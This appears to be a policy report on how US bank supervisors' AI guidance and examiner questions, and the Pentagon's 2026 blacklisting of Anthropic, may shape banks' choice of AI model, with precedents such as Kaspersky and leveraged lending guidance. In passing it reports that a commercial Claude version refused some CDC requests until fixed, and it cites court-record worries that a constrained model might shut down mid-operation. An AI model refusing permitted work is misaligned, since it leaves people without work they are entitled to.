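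The guide also covers generative AI, which the federal guidance on quantitative models leaves out, as PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) pointed out. By that autumn, a state bank supervised by the FDIC had been told by the FDIC that the April guidance did not cover its chatbot, while its state supervisor had a list of questions and documents that an examiner might use to inspect the same chatbot. If the state guide is the only document a compliance officer has on generative AI, they will probably use it.

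State agencies supervise most US banks, but the OCC supervises the main banks of several of the largest banking companies, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, because those banks have national charters. The state guide could therefore influence thousands of small AI purchases, while the OCC's framework could influence a few very large ones.

### Can a guide for examiners avoid becoming an expectation for banks?

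The OCC tried to stop its framework from becoming an expectation. It told banks that the document contained no enforceable standards and that they did not have to use it to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). In Morrison Foerster's summary, most of the components concern what a bank "may" or "could" do.

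But the OCC has now published a list of what its examiners may look for. A compliance officer with an upcoming examination has strong reason to read it, and will probably prepare an answer on each of the sixteen subjects. Some of the answers will require the bank to do something new, such as making an inventory of its AI systems. Once most banks have an inventory, a bank without one will look careless.

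The August rule lets examiners formally criticize a bank, through an MRA, for harmful departures from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. Few such standards exist yet for generative AI. If banks copy the framework for a few years, an examiner could cite their common practice as the standard, even though nobody required it. The examiner would still need to show actual or likely material harm, so a missing inventory would not be enough by itself.

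The OCC's wording is not entirely consistent either. It writes that AI's contribution to a bank's risks "should be identified, measured, monitored and controlled", which sounds like an expectation for banks. It tells examiners that no bank has to define a separate "risk appetite" for AI, meaning a statement of how much AI risk the bank will accept. Yet the governance component mentions that a board may establish one, which a nervous board might read as a suggestion to do so.

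Experience suggests that banks will follow the framework, though the evidence is thin. Schroeder wrote that banks "typically comply closely with such guidance" but gave no figures. Morrison Foerster told its clients that the framework sets no expectations but offers insight into what examiners may consider, which is a good reason to study it. Journalists also blur the difference between guidance and expectations. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) described state oversight as "giving banks expectations for documenting how they use it". The belief that models must be validated annually shows that banks may think they have a duty their supervisor never meant to create.

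There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly, so a bank that copies the November version might have to start again in a year. Examiners are supposed to adjust their work to each bank's size and to how much each use of AI matters. The framework could also make some banks less cautious. A bank that feared criticism for using any language model can now read that examiners should worry about consequences, and may stop holding up an internal drafting tool. In the choice rule, q would fall for the drafting tool and might rise for an agent that moves money.

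The OCC's disclaimer will probably do more to prevent formal criticism than to prevent imitation. Imitation would mostly affect paperwork and controls, because most of the components deal with those. By early December the framework was only a month old, too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

### The meeting about Mythos

Officials sent their most dramatic signal about AI at a private Treasury meeting on April 7, 2026, where Bessent and Powell warned bank chiefs about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos). According to press reports, officials also encouraged the banks to test the model.

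The warning and the encouragement are compatible, because a bank that tries Mythos on its own software may find the security holes before an attacker does. But if the reports are right, senior officials steered banks towards a particular company's model despite the Pentagon's label on that company, though only for security testing. A bank could use Mythos for those tests and still buy its AI for customer service or lending from another company, such as Google.

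The officials published no transcript, agenda or written advice. Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting, but only unnamed sources have described most of what the officials told the bankers. A regional bank had to learn from the news what its largest competitors had heard in person, and it could not tell whether the advice to test Mythos, if officials gave it, was meant for banks like itself.

A month later, on May 7, the OCC gave a similar message in its regular written report on risks to banks. It said AI is "significantly transforming" the cyber threats banks face by making attacks faster and letting less skilled people carry them out. It added that banks can also use AI to defend themselves, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). Every bank could read the report, but general remarks about AI give a bank much less direction on what to buy than a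 private meeting about one model does.

### What examiners have been asking

On June 12, 2026, Reuters published the first detailed account of examiners' questions, which The Standard also ran as *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map out their use of AI in riskier areas, such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners asked some of the questions in writing and others in conversation.

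Examiners asked whether an AI system could reach or infer data it was not supposed to have. They asked whether the bank had a "kill switch" to shut the system down, and who had the authority to use it. They also asked how the bank made sure that its AI suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's standards. One source said regulators also asked about exit strategies in case a supplier had a security breach.

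An examiner who asks about exit strategies can affect what a bank buys, even without favouring any supplier. A bank that has built its software around the special features of one model lacks the good answer available to a bank that can move its work to another company's model within a week, and it may choose a product that is easier to replace next time.

The sources told Reuters that supervisors were "not yet being prescriptive" and were gathering information, not restricting particular uses. They also said that the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. That is a little surprising, because the agencies had excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk management guidance two months before. Some of the systems in question, such as those for credit underwriting, may have been older kinds of AI that the guidance still covers. Examiners may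 also have kept asking their usual questions about language models after the guidance stopped covering them.

Officials have confirmed some of this. In May 2025 the GAO reported that some financial regulators had conducted AI-focused examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026), so examiners were looking at AI well before Mythos. In a May 2026 speech, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman acknowledged that banks were relying on existing risk-management frameworks for AI and suggested assessing whether supervisory guidance was "fit for the future". The Federal Reserve declined to comment on the June article, and the OCC did not respond to Reuters.

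The questions had become more specific by October 13, when Anand and colleagues, also for Reuters, reported the question about Chinese-developed technology. No federal agency is on record as asking it. The table below compares the support for the main claims.

| What officials reportedly did | Who says so |
|---|---|
| Conducted examinations focused on AI by May 2025 | GAO, on the record |
| Met bank chiefs about Mythos in April 2026 | Kevin Hassett, on the record; unnamed sources for most of the content |
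| Asked about suppliers, client data and kill switches | Three unnamed sources, June 2026 |
| Discussed AI in every bank examination | One unnamed source, June 2026 |
| Asked about advanced AI models at three US agencies | Two unnamed sources, October 2026 |
| Asked about Chinese-developed technology | Three unnamed sources, October 2026 |

Three sources are better than one, but readers cannot tell whether they were bankers or officials, or how many banks had received the question. A banker who resents the questions has a reason to talk to a reporter, and so does an official who wants the questions to influence all banks. Either way, a bank whose examiner had never mentioned China could now learn from the article that other examiners were asking about it.

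"Chinese-developed technology" could also mean several things. A bank might send its data to a service in China, run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, or buy an American product that contains a Chinese model. An examiner worried about customers' data leaving the country should object to the service and be fairly relaxed about the open-weight model, while one worried about hidden flaws in the model would have doubts about all three. If a bank doesn't know which worry prompted the question, the simplest response is to ban all Chinese-developed technology, though the bank may then give up useful models for no good reason.

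To answer the question, the bank may have to ask its suppliers what their products contain. The suppliers will then realise that their bank customers care. A software company that sells to fifty banks could drop a Chinese model from its product, and all fifty would stop using the model without having decided to.

### Has any bank changed its models?

No clear public case has emerged of a US bank replacing one AI model with another because of a supervisor's question. The closest reports are about banks' controls on AI agents, not whose models they use. *US banks tighten restrictions on AI agents over security concerns* (Attal, 2026), published by Syria's state news agency on November 23, cites unnamed people in banking and AI who said large and mid-sized US banks had tightened those controls. The report appeared less than three weeks after the OCC's framework, which may suggest a link, but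 it attributes the change to security concerns, which banks have regardless of examiners.

Crosman reported restrictions on Claude in Hong Kong at JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. US examiners do not appear to have prompted them, because if examiners had objected to Claude itself, the banks would have had more reason to block it in New York.

A survey gives a rough picture of the market before most of these signals. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 76% of respondents from the financial industry relied on OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. Among all respondents, 69% relied on OpenAI, just over half used Google's models and a little more than a third used Anthropic's. The survey ended before the Mythos meeting, the April guidance and the reported question about China, so it cannot show their effects. A second survey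 could show whether the shares had changed, but it would have to separate US banks from other firms and ask about Chinese models by name.

Even then, some of the effect would be hard to see. A bank that doesn't want to explain a Chinese model to its examiner may never approve one. It would have no contract to cancel and nothing to announce, and in a survey it would look the same as a bank that had never been interested.

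## Can government purchasing decisions move private firms' choice of AI model?

Contracts, blacklists and lawsuits leave public records, unlike bank examinations, which are confidential. The fullest record of how private firms react when the government rejects an AI supplier comes from the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. According to that record, one business partner switched to another company's model and more than a hundred customers raised concerns. Almost all of this evidence comes from executives at Anthropic, which was suing the government at the time.

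### How a government purchase can affect a private one

The government can influence firms' choice of AI model most directly through conditions in federal contracts. If the Army bars a software company from using a certain model in a system the Army is buying, the company and its subcontractors must comply. The company may then remove the model from everything it sells, including its products for banks, because maintaining two versions is expensive. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work, which would put many software companies in this position.

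Security approvals can steer firms towards a supplier. The main approval for online services is FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks how well a cloud service protects government data. A bank can't easily inspect an AI company's data centres, so its staff may be reassured that the government has already checked. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, approved Anthropic's Claude at FedRAMP's highest level. But a bank can learn little from the approval about whether the model gives sensible answers, because it concerns data security. There is also little public evidence of how much weight private buyers give the approval.

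Excluding an AI supplier from government purchasing can worry firms that sell nothing to the government. They might suspect that officials know of a security flaw, or fear that the supplier will run short of money. They might also fear that officials will hold their relationship with the supplier against them. Banks have more reason than most firms to fear this, because they deal with federal supervisors regularly.

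### What federal agencies require of AI suppliers

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the general rules for how agencies buy AI. Its memoranda bind the agencies, which write the requirements into their contracts with suppliers.

OMB issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Under M-25-22, a supplier needs an agency's explicit consent before it can train a commercial model on the agency's non-public data. Agencies must also guard against dependence on one supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data elsewhere. M-25-22 tells agencies to favour American-made AI, but it does not apply to national security systems.

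In December 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which carries out an executive order by President Trump against "woke AI". Its two principles for large language models are that a model should be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and that its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers. Suppliers must give agencies an acceptable-use policy, basic documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers.

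A bank could benefit from these rules without being subject to them. It needs similar documents for its own supplier checks, and a company that has prepared them for an agency can give them to the bank with little extra work. The preference for American AI might also make a cautious bank more wary of Chinese models.

But suppliers can make separate products for the government. Anthropic has offered a version called Claude Gov to national security agencies since March 2025. That year, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. When a supplier sells the government a separate version, a federal requirement may change nothing for a bank.

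The Pentagon went further than OMB. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", a term Anthropic would not accept.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts a mostly undisputed history. Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together since 2024 and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn they began discussing putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on how the military could use the model. Anthropic dropped all but two, which prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

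Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he would label the company a supply-chain risk unless it accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27. He suggested he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused the demand on February 26.

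The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his post would have covered a bank that issued payment cards to soldiers and used Claude to write code. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) was online by 5.31 p.m., so contractors' lawyers could read about the ban before the Pentagon had done any formal paperwork. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

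Hegseth issued the formal designation on March 3 under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers, Section 3252 of Title 10 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It was much narrower than his post. Under Section 3252, it kept Anthropic out of purchases for national security systems but did not stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to add the restriction to all current and future contracts.

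Financial agencies reacted quickly to Trump's post. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar announcement on March 2, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the week. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told staff to make Claude unavailable by removing it from a website. Anthropic also sued the Federal Reserve Board but later conceded there was no evidence that the Board had taken part.

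None of these agencies told the firms it regulates to do the same, as far as the court record shows. But the OCC is part of the Treasury, so a national bank could see that its supervisor's parent department had publicly dropped the product. The meeting about Mythos five weeks later sent a partly opposite signal.

### One switch and a hundred inquiries

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, so they were fully in force for only 27 days. In that time, defence contractors whose products relied on Claude began to reassess their dependence on Anthropic, and many looked for ways to end it. Several law firms had suggested to clients that contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with the company. Trade associations told the court about cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and members unsure what to do about products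 made with the help of Claude.

One Anthropic partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic to express what the company described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Anthropic predicted that if the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of 2026 revenue overall.

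These facts come mainly from sworn statements by Anthropic's executives. The government did not dispute them, but a company asking for an injunction has an incentive to emphasise the damage. The customers who inquired may also have kept using Claude. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers, so a hundred is a tiny share, although a hundred large ones could account for a lot of revenue.

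The partner in the one confirmed switch was working for the FDA, whose parent department was disabling Claude on the president's orders. The partner may have switched to give its government customer what it wanted, so the case does not show that purely private buyers were frightened.

Contractors also had a much stronger reason to switch than most banks do. Suppose a contractor earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon, and replacing Claude with the next-best model would cost $200,000 a year. Under the choice rule, the contractor should replace Claude if it sees more than a 0.2% chance of losing the Pentagon's business by keeping it. A bank with no military contracts would face a vaguer risk, such as a supervisor's disapproval.

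The prediction of lost billions is harder to assess. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so most of the loss would have to come from other customers. By September, Anthropic was claiming that it had already lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

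The government pointed to news reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The growth suggests that customers did not leave Claude en masse after the court intervened, but it cannot show what they would have done if the ban had lasted a year.

The court's order does not name any bank that dropped Claude. JPMorgan Chase had access to Mythos in April despite the Pentagon's label, but this was for cyber defence, which officials wanted banks to improve.

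The government also sent customers mixed signals, which would have made its lead hard to follow. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon official Emil Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, news reports suggested that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos.

### Why Lin ruled against the government

On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. The court objected to the broader punishment of Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

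The first claim was retaliation for speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government did not contest the second point. On motive, Lin relied on Trump's and Hegseth's words, including Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance", and on the timing of their posts, a day after Amodei's public refusal. A Pentagon memorandum written to justify the designation also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

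The government then had to show that it would have done the same anyway. It argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and had given the company a Top Secret clearance. The government also argued that contract talks are not protected speech. Lin rejected this, citing *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) among other Supreme Court cases. Governments have more freedom to react to speech by their contractors than by the public, but Lin held that this freedom did not extend to making other companies boycott a contractor.

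For its due process claim, Anthropic had to show both damage to its reputation and the loss of a legal right. Lin compared the label to the notices in *Wisconsin v. Constantineau*, which officials posted to name people as excessive drinkers and bar anyone from selling them alcohol. Anthropic had lost the right to be considered for government work. Without an emergency, the government should have first told the company its reasons and let it reply.

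Lin thought a reply from Anthropic might have mattered. The Pentagon's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic could have explained this in a letter before the designation.

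The claim most relevant to informal steering was that Hegseth's post broke administrative law. Courts can normally review an agency action only if it is final, meaning that it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. It argued that readers should therefore not have taken the post as an order, and that the formal designation was the only final action.

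Lin disagreed about the ban. The head of the department had written the post, which took effect immediately and ended with the words "This decision is final." The Pentagon could have enforced it by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Lin reasoned that courts could never strike down the most clearly unauthorised actions if an agency could avoid review by showing that it had no authority to act. She left open whether Hegseth's instruction to his own staff to designate Anthropic was also final, calling it a "close call".

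She ruled that the Treasury's and the FHFA's decisions to drop Claude were final and unlawful. The government won the claim about the SEC because the record showed that the agency had taken steps to comply, but not that it had made a final decision. The injunction does not cover what the FHFA does as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which it has controlled since 2008. That control lets the FHFA influence their choice of AI model far more directly than a bank examiner can influence a bank's.

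Lin also found that the designation did not fit Section 3252, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an "adversary", because openly refusing a contract term is neither sabotage nor subversion. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It did not tell Congress which milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, although the rules required it to come from the intelligence under secretary.

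### The government's case and the second court

The government had some good arguments. A military cannot easily rely on a supplier that might object to an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

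The government's lawyers also argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to check like ordinary hardware. If so, testing might miss something harmful in the next version. This argument is weak because it applies to every AI company. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

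This claim did better in Anthropic's separate challenge under the 2018 law, heard by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to pause the designation. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military purchases during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing two of the three judges worried that Claude was unpredictable, while the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

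On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable and took seriously the danger that an "overly constrained" model could shut down during an operation. Unlike Lin, the majority rejected the claim of retaliation, but it was also applying a different law. The 2018 law covers a supplier that might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority decided that this requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant only deliberate and deceptive subversion.

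CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned that any company insisting on limits in its contracts could now count as a security risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. But the Pentagon needs a way to keep a product out of its subcontractors' work, and the government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers were not enough.

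### What is still in force

| Government measure | Whom it restricts | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic | Federal agencies | Blocked, August 27 |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Any company doing business with the military | Struck down, August 27 |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Suppliers to national security systems | Struck down, August 27 |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors, for the Pentagon's information systems | Upheld, September 25 |

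The second designation allowed the Pentagon to keep labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk even after losing in San Francisco. Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The Pentagon was already moving to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, and Michael had said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reported.

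The outcome of both cases could still change. The government appealed against Lin's March injunction in April, and in late August the appeal was on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin refused to delay her August judgment even for a week. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling in the other case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

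Some contractors may do more than the law requires. The surviving designation concerns the Pentagon's systems, but Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider stopping all use of Anthropic's products. Stopping may be sensible for a company that cannot prove which of its code Claude wrote.

### What happened to Kaspersky

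Sales figures are available for an earlier case. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, because it feared the Russian government could use the software to spy. Congress wrote the exclusion into law that December. Private firms could still buy the software until the Commerce Department banned new sales in 2024.

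Kaspersky said its licences to federal agencies were worth less than $54,000, or about 0.03% of its annual US sales. Yet by its own figures, its North American sales fell by 8% in 2017 and by about a quarter in 2018, while its worldwide revenue grew in both years. Almost all of the decline must have come from customers outside the federal government.

The sales figures measure the effect of the whole campaign against Kaspersky, not just the formal exclusion. The retailer Best Buy stopped selling Kaspersky's products a few days before the order. The FBI had been privately warning companies about them, and newspapers reported in October 2017 that Russian spies had used the software to find secret American files.

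At least one British bank reacted to similar government advice. In December 2017 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised government departments not to use Russian antivirus software on systems that handled secret information. Barclays then stopped offering free Kaspersky software to new online customers, although it acknowledged that the advice was not meant for the public.

Security agencies, Congress and the press gave Kaspersky's customers much the same warning, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in 2018. The Pentagon called Anthropic a risk, but a judge called the accusation baseless and other officials praised the company's newest model. That difference may explain why Kaspersky's sales in the region clearly fell, while the best evidence that firms moved away from Claude is one switch and many worried inquiries. But antivirus software is also cheap and easy to replace,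 and a bank whose programmers use Claude every day would find it much harder to give up.

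## How far do firms follow guidance that does not bind them?

Some firms were legally required to give up Kaspersky or Claude, but guidance creates no such duty. Firms in some industries still treat it almost as law, while firms in others feel free to ignore it. The best evidence comes from interviews and from studies of corporate loans and crypto-assets. No published study has measured how guidance affects a firm's choice between AI models.

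### When firms treat guidance as binding

The broadest study is Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. Of the interviewees, 48% worked in industry, 26% were career officials at federal agencies, and 19% worked for unions or other non-governmental organisations. Of the 100 people outside the agencies, 58 had once been agency officials.

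Parrillo started with a few well-connected people, asked them who else knew about guidance, and then asked some of those people the same question. This is a good way to find knowledgeable people, but not a representative sample. He also let interviewees talk freely instead of giving them a questionnaire, so he cannot say what percentage of firms comply.

He concluded that firms often face "overwhelming practical pressure" to follow guidance unless the agency has given them individual permission to depart from it. He traced the pressure to four sources, which the table applies to a bank choosing an AI model.

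| Source of pressure | Why it makes firms comply | At a bank choosing an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The firm needs approval in advance | An official can simply withhold the approval | A bank needs no permission to buy a chatbot, but it does need permission to merge |
| The firm has a continuing relationship with the agency | The firm will need the officials' goodwill again | Examiners keep coming back |
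| Some of the firm's own staff favour compliance | They argue for the guidance inside the firm | Risk and legal staff can hold up a model |
| The agency might bring an enforcement case | A case is expensive even if the firm wins | Examiners can find out which models the bank uses, and criticism is costly |

Banks meet the last three conditions directly and the first indirectly, through their other applications. The August 2026 rule on supervisory criticism weakens only the fourth condition, because banks will still see the same examiners next year and their compliance staff will still have the same jobs.

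Parrillo also found that some firms felt little pressure to follow guidance, including smaller firms under the federal workplace safety agency, firms subject to the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work, and nonbank companies under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. These firms mostly have to worry about a single enforcement case that may never come. A bank and a nonbank lender could therefore respond quite differently to the same guidance on AI.

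A firm that dislikes a piece of guidance can ask for an exception, but Parrillo found that officials are sometimes inflexible, often for understandable reasons. Other firms want the agency to treat everyone alike, and one exception may lead to many more requests. Judging an unusual proposal also takes time and perhaps a senior official's approval. If a bank wanted to test a language model in a new way, its examiner would have to work out whether the new tests were good enough, and could avoid that work by asking for the usual ones. Some firms never ask for an exception because they fear damaging their relationship with the officials.

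In an influential 1992 article, the law professor Robert Anthony accused agencies of deliberately using guidance to coerce firms while pretending that it was optional. Parrillo thinks the pressure on firms comes mostly from the way Congress designed the regulatory schemes, and rarely from bad faith. He thinks the officials who write guidance can do little about it. If he is right, banks will feel pressure to follow the OCC's AI framework even if the OCC sincerely tells them that it creates no expectations.

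Parrillo's explanation should apply to AI about as well as to anything else banks do, but his evidence on banks is thin. About half of his interviewees were experts on the Environmental Protection Agency or the Food and Drug Administration. Only 4% to 11%, or between five and fifteen people, were experts on the banking agencies. He also did the interviews years before banks could buy large language models, so his evidence cannot show how often a bank would give up a model it wanted.

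### The leveraged lending guidance of 2013

Loans are easier to count than conversations with examiners. In March 2013, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued guidance on leveraged lending, which means loans to companies that already have a lot of debt relative to their earnings. These loans often fund takeovers.

The agencies asked each bank to define which of its loans counted as leveraged, set limits on them, check that borrowers could repay from their earnings, and test how the loans would perform in a downturn. They wanted banks to apply sound standards even to loans meant for sale to investors.

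In the best-known passage, the agencies wrote that debt of more than six times a company's yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation "raises concerns for most industries". The agencies also looked for evidence that a borrower could repay all of its senior secured debt, or about half of its total debt, within five to seven years.

No bank broke the law by making a loan at seven times earnings, although the GAO later concluded that the guidance was legally a rule for purposes of congressional review. In November 2014, about twenty months after issuing the guidance, the agencies clarified what they expected in published answers to frequently asked questions. The same day, they released the results of their yearly review of large loans shared among several lenders, in which leveraged lending was one of their main concerns.

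Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the leveraged lending guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies had clarified it. Leveraged lending then moved towards nonbank lenders. The nonbanks' lending policies were no laxer than the banks', but they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the loans they were now making.

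In the agencies' own data on large shared loans, regulated banks' share of new term loans to riskier companies also fell notably only after the 2014 clarification.

The differences between lenders make this strong evidence. Nonbanks gained some business, whereas a fall in companies' demand for leveraged loans should have hurt all lenders. The effect also appeared mainly at the banks that supervisors watched most closely, which would be odd if banks had become more cautious on their own. The comparison is not perfect, because large banks also differ from small ones in other ways, including the kinds of borrower they serve.

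It is less clear why banks waited for the clarification. The 2013 text already contained the figure of six times earnings, so the delay does not simply show that banks ignore vague guidance and obey specific guidance. Banks may not have known how strictly examiners would apply the number or exactly which loans it covered. They may also have learned from the 2014 announcements that the agencies were serious. In the choice rule, the first explanation concerns which loans had a high q, and the second concerns how high q was for all of them. Some banks may also just have needed time to change their procedures. We cannot distinguish between these explanations from the timing alone.

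Whichever explanation is right, banks changed their lending when supervisors followed up on the published text. This fits the theory that extreme vagueness can make firms do too little. Banks might respond similarly to the OCC's November 2026 framework for AI, which lists many subjects for examiners to consider but has no benchmark like six times earnings. Its effect on banks' choices could therefore stay small until examiners start explaining which answers they find unsatisfactory. Compliance officers may learn more about what matters from the first round of examinations than from the framework.

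Banks might abandon a particular AI model more readily than they abandoned leveraged loans, because they would give up much less. A bank that turned down a loan at seven times earnings lost the fees and interest, whereas a bank that drops one model can usually buy another that is nearly as good. However, banks may find it harder to work out which models to avoid. A supervisor can calculate a borrower's debt ratio in minutes, but there is no agreed number for how risky a language model is.

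### The FDIC's letters about crypto-assets

The FDIC intervened more directly when banks became interested in crypto-assets such as Bitcoin. On April 7, 2022, it asked the banks it supervises to report any crypto activities they had started or planned. By January 2023, it knew of 96 banks that were interested or already involved. Some wanted to hold customers' crypto-assets for safekeeping or help customers trade them through another company.

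Between March 2022 and May 2023, the FDIC also sent individual banks what became known as pause letters. It later released 25 of them, addressed to 24 institutions, according to Compliance Cohort's *FDIC Releases Documents on Crypto-Related Supervision*. *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), by the agency's inspector general, reports that some of the letters asked the bank for more information before it went ahead with crypto activities, while others asked it to "pause all crypto asset-related activities" or not to proceed with any.

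The letters did not say when the FDIC would finish its review. When one bank asked the agency to approve its plans, the FDIC replied that its procedure did not provide for a "non-objection", a supervisor's statement that it does not object. It asked the bank not to proceed until it had received feedback, though that feedback might not amount to permission.

By August 2023 the FDIC had given feedback to some of the banks. Others had dropped their plans or were no longer under FDIC supervision, and the rest were still waiting. The inspector general counted each group, but FDIC management had the numbers blacked out in the public version of the report.

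Travis Hill, a longtime critic of the FDIC's approach to cryptoassets, released 175 documents on its supervision of them in February 2025, soon after becoming the agency's acting chairman. He described banks that had faced repeated requests for information, long silences and instructions to stop. Orrick's *FDIC releases documents on cryptoasset supervision and plans policy reevaluation* (2025) reported Hill's statement that this resistance led many banks to abandon their plans. The FDIC's announcement also quotes his earlier remark that many people thought the agency was "closed for business" on the subject.

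Grewal (2025), the chief lawyer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, made a stronger accusation in testimony to a House committee. He argued that the FDIC hid what it was doing when it joined other regulators in January 2023 in declaring that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any type of customer. The FDIC was still sending pause letters at the time. But the declaration was about which customers a bank could serve, and the letters were about the bank's own crypto-asset activities, so the two did not flatly contradict each other. Coinbase also had an obvious interest in making it easier for banks to get involved in crypto.

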